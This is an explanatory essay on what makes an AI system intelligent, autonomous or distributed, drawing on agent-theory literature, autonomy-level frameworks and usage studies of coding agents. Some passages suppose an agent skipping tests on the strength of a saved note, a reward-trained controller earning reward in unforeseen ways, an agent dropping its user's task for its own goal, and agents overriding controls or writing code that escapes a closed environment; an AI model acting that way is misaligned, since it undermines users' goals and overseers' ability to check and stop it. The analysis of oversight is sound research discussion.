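The grid below classifies the six systems using a simple definition of each label. A system counts as intelligent if it reasons or learns, and autonomous if it operates without direct intervention and has some control over what it does. It is distributed if it runs on separate computers at the same time, multi-agent if it contains several interacting agents, and mobile if it can move to another computer while running.

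| System | Intelligent | Autonomous | Distributed | Multi-agent | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payroll program | No | Slightly, if it starts itself | Possibly | No | No |
| Single-question chatbot | Yes, if reasoning is enough | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, if reasoning is enough | Yes, within its permissions | Yes, if the model runs on a remote server | No | No |
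| Fleet of coding agents | Yes, if reasoning is enough | Yes, within its permissions | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Program that moves between servers | Not necessarily | Yes | No, it runs on one computer at a time | Not by itself | Yes |

Franklin and Graesser don't consider the payroll program an agent, but the table includes it because a program can be distributed or start itself without being one. The chatbot and the coding agent may share the same weights, so they have the same entry for intelligence, and only the scaffold makes them differ in autonomy.

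## Does an intelligent agent have to learn?

The grid above lists a chatbot and a coding agent as intelligent "if reasoning is enough" because researchers disagree about what makes an agent intelligent. Hayes-Roth required an agent to reason about what it perceives and what to do next. Nwana declined to define intelligence but considered the ability to learn a key attribute of any intelligent being, though he allowed that learning may just mean performing better over time. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals in many environments, whatever mechanism it uses.

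Hayes-Roth's criterion doesn't require an intelligent agent to learn, but Nwana's does. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't mention learning, but an agent could hardly score well on it without learning.

### A heating controller in five designs

Russell and Norvig's textbook describes four basic agent designs and a way to make any of them learn. A home heating controller can illustrate all five.

A simple reflex agent chooses its action from the current percept alone. An ordinary thermostat is an example, since it switches the heating on if the room is below 20°C and off otherwise. It works well as long as the temperature is all the information it needs, but if someone leaves a window open in January, it will run the heating all night.

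A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it can't currently sense. To do this, it needs a model of how the room changes and how the heating affects it. If the temperature drops by two degrees in five minutes while the heating is on, the controller can infer that a window is open and follow a different rule, such as waiting until the temperature stops falling.

A goal-based agent has a description of the situation it should bring about and works out which actions lead there. Suppose a heating controller's goal is 20°C at 7 a.m., the room is at 16°C, and in the controller's model heating adds 2°C an hour. The controller calculates that it needs two hours and starts at 5 a.m. Nobody has to write a rule for the starting time, which changes if the residents move the goal to 8 a.m.

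A utility-based agent can judge how good an outcome is, not only whether it meets a goal. Suppose heating costs 10p an hour before 5 a.m. and 30p an hour afterwards. Heating from 5 to 7 costs 60p and meets the goal. Heating from 3 to 5 costs only 20p, but the room cools to 19°C by 7, one degree short of the goal. If the residents would pay 25p to avoid losing that degree, the early start has a total cost of 45p, so the controller chooses it. If they would pay 50p, the total is 70p, so the controller waits until 5.

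None of these controllers has to learn. If the house is badly insulated and really warms by only 1.5 degrees an hour, the goal-based controller will start at 5 and be a degree short every morning.

Russell and Norvig's learning agent would correct this. It has four parts:

- The performance element chooses actions, and it can have any of the four designs above.
- The critic judges the results against a fixed standard. Here it reports that the room was only 19°C at 7 a.m.
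- The learning element uses that report to change the performance element. It lowers the estimate to 1.5 degrees an hour, so the next day the heating starts at 4:20.
- The problem generator suggests actions that may be worse in the short run but are informative, such as running the boiler at a lower temperature one night to see whether the house still warms up in time.

The standard has to be outside the agent's control. A controller that could redefine "warm" as 19°C would have no reason to improve.

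In these designs, reasoning and learning are independent. The utility-based controller compares plans but may never get better at it, and a thermostat that adjusts its threshold whenever the residents turn the dial learns a little without planning.

### Brooks's case against internal models

Much early agent research assumed that capable behaviour requires an explicit symbolic model. Müller (1998), in *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, traces most deliberative agents to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

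One influential deliberative design gives the agent explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the version by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff that Müller describes, the agent repeats a cycle. It generates options from recent events, deliberates about them, adds the ones it selects to its intentions, acts, and takes in new events. It then drops any intention that it has fulfilled or that has become impossible. A heating controller of this kind might intend to warm the house for a family returning at six, and drop that intention if they send a message that they are staying away. The controller reasons about what to do, but it need not learn its plans, because a programmer could have supplied them all.

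In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the assumption that an agent needs such a model. He divided a robot into activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and acting. This is the subsumption architecture that Sumpy later used. In a robot, the low layers avoid collisions and the higher ones pursue goals. Brooks reported that a series of mobile robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

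For example, one layer of a heating controller could switch the heating on below 20°C, and a second could block it whenever a sensor on the window frame detects that the window is open. This controller handles the open window as well as the model-based one does, without a model of the house.

Müller also describes robots, designed by Luc Steels, that collect samples on a distant planet. A robot carrying a sample drops crumbs, and a robot without one follows the crumbs and picks them up. The crumbs form trails towards places where samples are common, and the robots use these trails instead of a map. In a simulation, this noticeably improved the robots' performance.

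These examples are good evidence that some capable behaviour needs no internal symbolic model, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general. Müller credited Brooks's robots with exploring rooms, building maps and planning routes, but in 1998 he knew of none that could do complex tasks requiring cooperation or reasoning from ends to means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, repeat another common objection, that a purely reactive agent can cope only with situations its designer anticipated. The layered heating controller has this problem if someone leaves open a door that has no sensor.

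*General agents contain world models* (2025) opposes Brooks's position, as its title indicates. But a world model needn't consist of symbols a programmer could read, so an agent might have one and still lack the symbolic model that researchers in the deliberative tradition thought necessary.

Language-model agents don't fit neatly on either side. A coding agent may write out a plan in English, which is symbolic, but no programmer gave it rules for deriving the plan. It also works in a software environment, which *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, recommended for agent research. The paper argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are cheaper than experiments with robots.

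### Measuring success across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid the dispute about mechanisms. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

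The terms mean the following:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$.
- $\pi$ is a function that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far, and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
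- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 11 bits to describe counts half as much as one that takes 10.

Legg and Hutter give an example that fits the heating controller, in which an agent observes cold, warm or hot and receives a reward of 0, 1 or 0.3 respectively. A thermostat would do well in this environment but fail in almost all others, so its universal intelligence would be very low. They say the same of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played chess superbly but could do nothing else.

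By their measure, Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The learner usually repeats whatever has worked best, but one time in ten it tries something at random. If an electrician wired the heating backwards, so that "on" meant "off", this learner could discover the mistake from its rewards, whereas a thermostat would keep turning the heating off when the room was cold.

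Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and learning, and don't require any particular one. But an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, and the same action may be right in one and wrong in another. To do well in many environments, it has to use its experience. The function $\pi$ never changes, so the agent improves only because the history it takes as input gets longer.

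There are two main objections to the measure. The first is that no program can calculate $K$ exactly, which Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* makes it hard to build a usable test. The second is to Legg and Hutter's decision to give simple environments more weight, which they base on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Different weights could rank the same two agents differently. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

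### Four ways a language-model agent might learn

People who disagree about whether language-model agents learn often have different processes in mind. Suppose a coding agent is working on a project whose tests fail unless a database is running.

The agent's model may have learned in training, when the developer adjusted its weights, that tests often need a database. In this sense every language model has learned. But a model with frozen weights and no training process attached has only the performance element of Russell and Norvig's learning agent. The learning element ran earlier, on the developer's computers.

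If the agent doesn't know that the tests need the database, it may run them, read the error message and start the database. The message stays in the record of the task, so the agent can avoid the same mistake an hour later. This adaptation within a context lasts only as long as the record. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes a related case, a reinforcement-learning system called AdA. Training on varied tasks taught AdA to learn new tasks from a few examples, which it could still do after training ended.

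By Legg and Hutter's account, a language model with frozen weights should still count as adapting to its environment if its actions improve as a result of the growing history it receives. Like their agent, it is a fixed function of that history. Nwana's looser standard requires only better performance over time. Some people would still deny that adaptation within a context is learning, because the weights stay the same.

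The adaptation can outlast the task if the scaffold saves a note, such as "start the database before running the tests", and a new instance reads it in a later session. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, describes a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues in which this kind of written memory was central. The simulation had 25 characters in a virtual town, each run by a language model with a store of memories. The software scored memories from 1 to 10 for importance to help choose which to include in the next prompt. The model also periodically drew general conclusions from recent memories, and the software stored those too.

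van Lier and Munoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that something like this is necessary for being an agent at all. They require an agent's actions and goals to depend on a history it can access, a repertoire that adapts, and its external environment. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that combining Park's design with tools might produce one.

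Finally, the developer can update the weights after deployment, for example by training on records of the agent's work. Every instance would then have the lesson about databases without having to read a note. The developer can update the system continuously while people use it, or train a new version separately and release it later. The deployed system itself keeps changing only in the first case.

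Calling a product an agent doesn't show which of these it does. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, claim that all AI agents are learning agents that constantly absorb new information. They cite Russell and Norvig's textbook, but a textbook's account of possible designs can't show how current products work. Evaluations don't always show whether an agent learns either. Lassiter and Bent list cost and speed among the measures of "learning and adaptation", but an agent with frozen weights and no memory could do well on both. A more informative test would give an agent the same kind of task repeatedly and check whether it improves within a session, between sessions, or only when the developer releases a new version.

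### Butlin's argument that agency depends on learning

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a certain kind of learning is needed to be an agent at all, not just an intelligent one. He starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. On this theory, a bird that has learned to eat red pellets performs an action when it pecks at one, because learning connected an internal state that indicates red pellets to pecking.

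Butlin thinks this condition is too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to connect internal patterns that indicate pandas to the output "panda", but it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal. Its training was supervised, meaning that it was given the correct answer for each input, and its own answers had no effect on which input came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect what it encounters next, so it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and argues that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process with this sensitivity.

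One of his examples is Q-learning, in which the system keeps an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward for the action, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $Q(s', a')$ is the system's current estimate of the value of the most promising action in that state. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

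Suppose a heating controller receives a reward of 1 if the house is warm at 7 a.m. and nothing before then. Its estimates of the value of each action start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. On the first morning, it happens to heat the house at 5 and at 6. Heating at 5 brings no reward, so that estimate stays at 0. Heating at 6 leads to the reward, so the error is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.5. On the second morning, heating at 5 still brings no immediate reward, but it leads to a state where the estimate for heating is now 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for heating at 5 rises to 0.225 because it helps the controller earn the reward at 7.

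An engineer could use supervised learning to train a second controller to behave exactly like the first. According to Butlin, the copy is not an agent, because nothing in its own training was sensitive to the effects of its actions. He says the first controller remains an agent even if the engineer stops it learning, because its past learning still explains what it does.

Butlin applied this to language models such as GPT-3 and concluded that a model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. According to Sorbonne Université, his 2024 paper treats basic chatbots as borderline, accepts with reservations chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and accepts Park's characters because their memories let them learn which outputs are useful. A coding agent would clearly qualify if its developer had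 trained it by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where the result of each tool call affects the next call.

Butlin discusses an objection from Daniel Dennett, who asked why learning should matter when evolution or design could produce the same arrangement. Butlin answers that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, though this won't persuade Franklin and Graesser, who count the thermostat as one. He also suggests that agents may need some independence from their designers' knowledge, which is what Russell and Norvig mean by autonomy. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers an alternative criterion based on present abilities, which is that an agent can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By that criterion, a planning program could be an agent even if a programmer supplied its model, whereas Butlin excludes such programs because they haven't learned.

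Butlin accepts a system that learned only by playing Atari games as an agent, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that engineered systems may need to learn by interacting with the physical world, and that training in a simulation may not be enough.

The reply to Butlin seems right when the question is what a system can do now. If the two heating controllers behave identically, they will produce the same bills and the same failures. But training history is still useful evidence, because in practice copies are rarely exact. A controller trained to imitate an engineer may repeat the engineer's mistakes, while one trained on reward may find a way to earn it that the engineer never considered.

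### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

A system with frozen weights can be more than a passive tool. For example, a coding agent can delete files, respond to error messages and try another method when the first one fails, all without updating its weights. Under both Butlin's theory and Franklin and Graesser's definition, a system that has stopped learning can still be an agent.

Freezing the weights makes testing easier because the deployed model is the same as the tested one. If the developer keeps updating the weights, the test results apply to an earlier version, and the current one may have drifted from it. Lassiter and Bent define agent drift as a progressive deviation from an agent's original behaviour, performance, decision-making or intent. One framework they describe checks for drift partly by comparing whether the agent's outputs remain similar and whether it still uses its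 tools in the same order.

An agent with written memory can start behaving differently even if its weights never change. Suppose evaluators examine a coding agent with an empty memory and find that it always runs the tests before finishing. Three months later, after several false alarms, the agent saves a note that the tests in this project are unreliable, and new instances read the note and skip the tests. Evaluators who examined the weights again would find no difference, so they would also need a copy of the agent's memory to reproduce the new behaviour.

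## What makes an agent autonomous?

Agent research uses the word "autonomous" in at least five senses. A thermostat is autonomous in the sense that it can run for years without anyone intervening. A coding agent may stop after a minute to ask its user a question, but many people would still call it more autonomous than the thermostat because it works out for itself how to do what the user wants.

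### Five meanings of autonomy

Autonomy most often means freedom from intervention. Wooldridge and Jennings use this meaning in the weak notion of agency, for which they cite a paper by Cristiano Castelfranchi. They use the word the same way elsewhere, though they concede that autonomy is difficult to define precisely.

An agent can also be autonomous in how it pursues an objective. The usual encyclopedia definition requires only that the agent can change its methods, so someone else may choose the objective and watch every step. A coding agent meets this definition if it tries changing a second file after a change to the first fails to fix a bug.

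Russell and Norvig consider an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it has perceived and learned itself rather than on what its designer knew. A heating controller that learns how fast the house warms up is therefore more autonomous than one whose engineer entered the figure, even if nobody supervises either of them.

A fourth meaning is the ability to generate one's own goals, which is how Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define autonomy in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They note that Castelfranchi also characterises autonomy through motivation. For this they cite the same paper that Wooldridge and Jennings cite for freedom from intervention, which helps explain how the meanings got mixed up.

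Finally, autonomy can mean permission to act unsupervised. The user of a coding agent may let it run any command or insist on approving each one. The model and its tools are the same either way, so this kind of autonomy can change quickly.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno arrange everything in the world into a hierarchy. An object has attributes, such as its colour, and a set of actions it is capable of. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to achieve. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals. A later chapter, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, writes the last two steps like this, where the bar means "such that" and ∅ is the empty set:

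$$\text{Agent} = [\,\text{Object} \mid \text{goals} \neq \varnothing\,]$$

$$\text{AutonomousAgent} = [\,\text{Agent} \mid \text{motivations} \neq \varnothing\,]$$

The goal may belong to someone else, which makes the class of agents large. A coffee cup on a table is an object. When a person fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and it becomes an object again when it no longer serves anyone's purpose. A waiter who finds a half-full cup of lemon tea has to judge whether it is still someone's agent before clearing the table. Even a rock is an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Luck and d'Inverno accept these results because they think acting *for* someone is essential to being an agent.

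If a cup gets its goal from another agent, and that agent got its goal from a third, something has to start the chain. Autonomous agents start it, because their goals come from their motivations. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, but it isn't itself a state of affairs that anyone could bring about. Luck and d'Inverno also describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres to cars, but it may replace them with the goal of recharging if its power runs low, and it can generate the goal of pausing if it is about to overheat. An ordinary program is an agent but not an autonomous one, because it has only the goals given to it by its programmer, who is autonomous.

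The robot example shows a weakness in the scheme. A motivation is not supposed to be a describable state of the environment, but the robot's hunger means maintaining its power levels, which seems to be such a state. If this counts as a motivation, one could say that a thermostat has a motivation of warmth and generates the goal of heating the room whenever it gets cold. The scheme needs a further condition to exclude the thermostat, probably that an agent must choose between competing motivations.

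It is also debatable how far such goals are the agent's own. In Luck and colleagues' mechanism, each motivation has a strength that may rise and fall, as hunger does. The agent retrieves the goal that would best satisfy its motivations from a store of goals. A designer could supply both the motivations and the store, in which case the agent would generate its own goals but have very little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

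Luck and colleagues contrast this all-or-nothing autonomy with independence, which comes in degrees. One scheme they discuss, by Barber and Martin, measures an agent's autonomy by its influence over a decision. An agent has complete autonomy if it decides alone, less as more agents share the decision, and none if it only follows commands. In the all-or-nothing sense, an agent that generates its own goals can ask an expert for help without losing autonomy, because it chose to ask. By definition, nobody can control this kind of autonomy from outside, although designers can choose motivations that constrain it. Luck and colleagues warn that it could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles.

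### The thermostat and the coding agent compared

| Meaning of autonomy | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without intervention | Yes, for years | Yes, but usually for minutes at a time |
| Chooses its own methods | No, it has only one | Yes |
| Relies on its own experience | No | Partly |
| Generates its own goals | No, unless keeping warm counts as a motivation | Mostly no, though it sets subgoals |
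| Has permission to act unsupervised | Yes | Depends on the user's settings |

The thermostat is at least as autonomous as the coding agent in the first and last rows, but less autonomous in the second and third. Calling either one "more autonomous" therefore means very little without saying in what sense.

The third row depends on what we count as the coding agent's experience. Error messages in the record of its task clearly count. Its weights come from training, which could be seen as either the model's past experience or the developer's way of building in knowledge. A developer who chooses the training data and rewards strongly influences what the model learns but, unlike a thermostat's designer, doesn't write the resulting rules.

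The fourth row is also a little uncertain. Luck and d'Inverno say that software agents adopt their users' goals, and that their autonomy depends on whether they can function independently of those users and modify their goals as circumstances change. A coding agent asked to repair a program may set itself the subgoal of starting a database. This subgoal derives from the user's goal, so setting it seems closer to choosing a method than to generating a goal. An agent that abandoned the repair because it preferred to redesign the program would be a better example of goal generation.

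### Five levels, one research task

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. Of the meanings of autonomy, permission to act unsupervised is the closest to this definition. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another agent. Each of the paper's five levels of autonomy corresponds to a role for the user.

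To show the differences, they keep everything else constant. The agent always has the same model, the same computer and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. The user always asks for help finding out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

**Level 1, operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. When they open a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data, but it doesn't act on its suggestions without approval.

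At **level 2 (collaborator)**, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. They divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

At **level 3 (consultant)**, the agent does most of the planning and work. It asks the user which areas of the literature to explore in more depth and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit the output.

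At **level 4**, the user is an **approver**. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, for instance when an analysis tool requires a key, or when it needs approval for something the user listed in advance. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks for confirmation, whereas a level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

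At **level 5 (observer)**, the agent produces the whole report alone and works around any obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot otherwise affect what it does.

A coding agent that runs commands without approval isn't necessarily at level 5, because the user may still be able to interrupt it and give new instructions. If it often stops to ask which of two approaches to take, it is closer to level 3.

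### Is autonomy separate from capability?

This example holds the model constant to support Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from an agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can have a lot, for instance if it runs in the background all day doing calculations that nobody checks. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which in their examples depends on the tools an agent has, so the background calculator has high autonomy but low agency.

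The claim is more convincing for lowering autonomy than for raising it. A developer can make any agent stop and ask. The developer can just as easily remove those stops from a weak agent, but the agent would then probably produce a bad report on a long research task. Capability affects how much autonomy is worth giving an agent, even though it doesn't determine how much the agent has. Feng and colleagues accept that capability has an influence.

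Under one proposal, an outside body would issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate. The certificates could also help people who combine several agents to spot problems, such as a system in which every agent is at level 1 and waits for somebody to assign it work.

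The proposed test for assigning an autonomy level is called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, the evaluators repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to succeed.

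This test doesn't fit the definition very well, because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends partly on capability. Suppose an agent never consults anyone and fails most of its tasks. By the definition it has high autonomy, because its design leaves the user out, but the test would give it a low level or none. The test would work better on a capable agent that requires approval, because that agent would stall in the first round.

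### How much autonomy people give coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines autonomy in actual use. The company analysed millions of interactions with its Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, provided whole sessions. Its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, provided a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls that Anthropic couldn't join into sessions.

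For Claude Code, the main measure was turn length, the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (exceeded by only one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. Anthropic calls the measure imperfect, and a long turn could also just mean a slow model.

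An agent's settings show what it may do without permission. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction however they supervised.

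Claude Code also limits its own freedom from intervention by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of the times it stopped itself.

Claude classified the API tool calls: 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

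A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures who makes the decisions, which the numbers above do not. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This fits the table above fairly well, since the agent had much more autonomy over methods than over goals. But planning decisions also include which approach to take, so Claude's 30% share of them doesn't mean it chose 30% of the goals.

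Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. It also took about 12 actions per prompt for users whom the classifier rated as experts in the task, but only 5 for novices. An expert can apparently start a long stretch of unsupervised work with one precise instruction and still choose the goal.

### Why METR's time horizon is a different measure

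People discussing autonomy often cite another number, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, and newer models have since scored higher. The figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 ran for five hours, or that anyone allowed it to.

METR estimates how long each task would take a human, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes. As Anthropic points out, the evaluation also has no human interaction and no real-world consequences, so it leaves out the questions, approvals and interruptions that limit an agent in use.

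If a user required approval for every command from a model with a five-hour horizon, its horizon would stay the same, but it would have almost no permission to act unsupervised. The thermostat, by contrast, has had permission to run the heating for years but would fail practically any task that takes a person time and thought.

Anthropic says that the horizon and its own turn durations are not directly comparable, but that together they suggest users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because a model could do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. The smooth rise in turn length between model releases is better evidence, since it suggests that people were still learning to use freedom that existing models could handle.

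### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should stop short of the highest level of autonomy. They rank autonomy by how much a model controls a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model selects one of two paths, selects a tool and its inputs, and determines whether the program continues and with which step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

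They begin by reviewing 14 values, including safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and asking what happens to each as a user gives up more control. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent can assist with more tasks. But errors can build up over many steps, and an agent with access to more systems can leak more data or do more damage if an attacker takes it over.

The step to the top level matters most because developers no longer decide which code the agent can use. At the lower levels they do, so they can block it from contacting third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code might create a breach they didn't foresee, or override the controls altogether. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and that systems under some human control offer a better balance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers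 indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by cross-checking different warning systems.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines "fully autonomous" in two different ways. In its table of levels, an agent qualifies if it creates and executes new code, which would cover an everyday coding agent that writes and runs a short script, even if the user reads the script first. Elsewhere the paper specifies code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent that stays within its permissions. The second definition is much more plausible. An agent can also do harm without writing code. For example, an agent with one fixed tool for making bank transfers could empty an account.

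Mitchell and colleagues discuss some counterarguments from supporters of full autonomy, including that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help with climate change or hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This seems right as a response to this argument, which doesn't show that the benefits depend on people giving up all control.

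Human involvement doesn't always make an agent safer. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. If the material is too complex for the user to understand, the user's input may introduce errors. If the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, its mistakes can't affect the outside world. Anthropic adds that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Somebody who has approved two hundred harmless commands may not read the next one carefully. On this view, being able to notice a problem and stop the agent in time matters more than approving every action.

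Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and its data don't show that users who interrupt the agent more often also catch important mistakes. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so monitoring and interrupting an agent may work less well in medicine or law. The point about approvals still seems sound, but it doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, who never ask for approval of every action. They want reliable ways to override an agent and clear limits on what it can do, and a user who can interrupt a coding agent has at least part of what they want.

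They might really disagree about the two exceptions. When a user understands the material less well than the agent does, removing the user's input may improve the report, but the user can still keep the ability to stop the work, since even a level 5 agent has an off-switch. A closed environment is a constraint set by people, so Mitchell and colleagues could accept an agent that writes any code inside one, but they would object if it could write code that gets out.

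## Is a system running on many computers one agent or many?

To measure an agent's autonomy, one has to know which thing is the agent. This is much less obvious for a language model than for a thermostat, because one conversation may run on many processors and one set of weights may serve thousands of conversations. Researchers met a simpler version of the problem in the 1970s, when they began to spread a single task over several computers.

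### Why researchers wanted distribution

Nwana lists several reasons for distributing a system. Computers working in parallel can be faster, and if one fails another may take over. Some problems are too big for one central system, or too important to depend on it. Other problems are naturally distributed because their data arise in different places, as in air-traffic control.

*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes a research tool for studying problems of this last kind. It simulates a network that tracks vehicles by their sound. Each computer in the network, called a node, receives data from acoustic sensors in its own part of the area. A sensor estimates the frequency and rough position of a sound, but its range is limited and it makes many errors. A node that relied on one sensor might miss a real lorry, put it in the wrong place or report one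 that didn't exist. Comparing readings from several sensors would correct many of these errors, but sending all the raw data where it was needed would take too much communication.

The nodes therefore share tentative conclusions. A node combines related signals into groups, groups into vehicles, and vehicles into patterns, such as several vehicles travelling in formation. At any of these stages it can send another node a hypothesis, with a number showing how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose one node has tracked a lorry heading east. It sends this hypothesis to its eastern neighbour, which uses it to work out what to look for in its own noisy data, and roughly where. If the neighbour finds matching signals, both nodes can treat their conclusions as better supported.

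Nodes can also send each other goals, such as finding a vehicle in a certain place. The receiving node can give less weight to a hypothesis from an unreliable sender, or lower priority to a goal from a sender with little authority over it.

In a pilot experiment, Lesser and Corkill gave each of three copies of the speech program Hearsay-II one segment of a speech signal. The network performed well, and its performance declined only gradually when up to half the messages were lost. It coped less well with wrong conclusions, because a node with noisy data often reached one quickly and sent it to the others, which wasted time on it even when their own data were good.

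### Nodes, modules and processors

Nwana thought the agents in the vehicle testbed were, strictly speaking, "not that autonomous". He described each one as a knowledge source, a specialised module that shared global knowledge of the problem with the others. They cooperated only in a basic way, by reading from and writing to a blackboard, a shared store of hypotheses.

Nwana's description doesn't match the 1983 design very well. Lesser and Corkill give every node its own blackboard and knowledge sources. Each node is a complete Hearsay-II system that could solve the whole problem if it had all the data. Nwana cites a 1987 paper, so he may have had a later version in mind, but his description fits the modules inside a node better than the nodes themselves.

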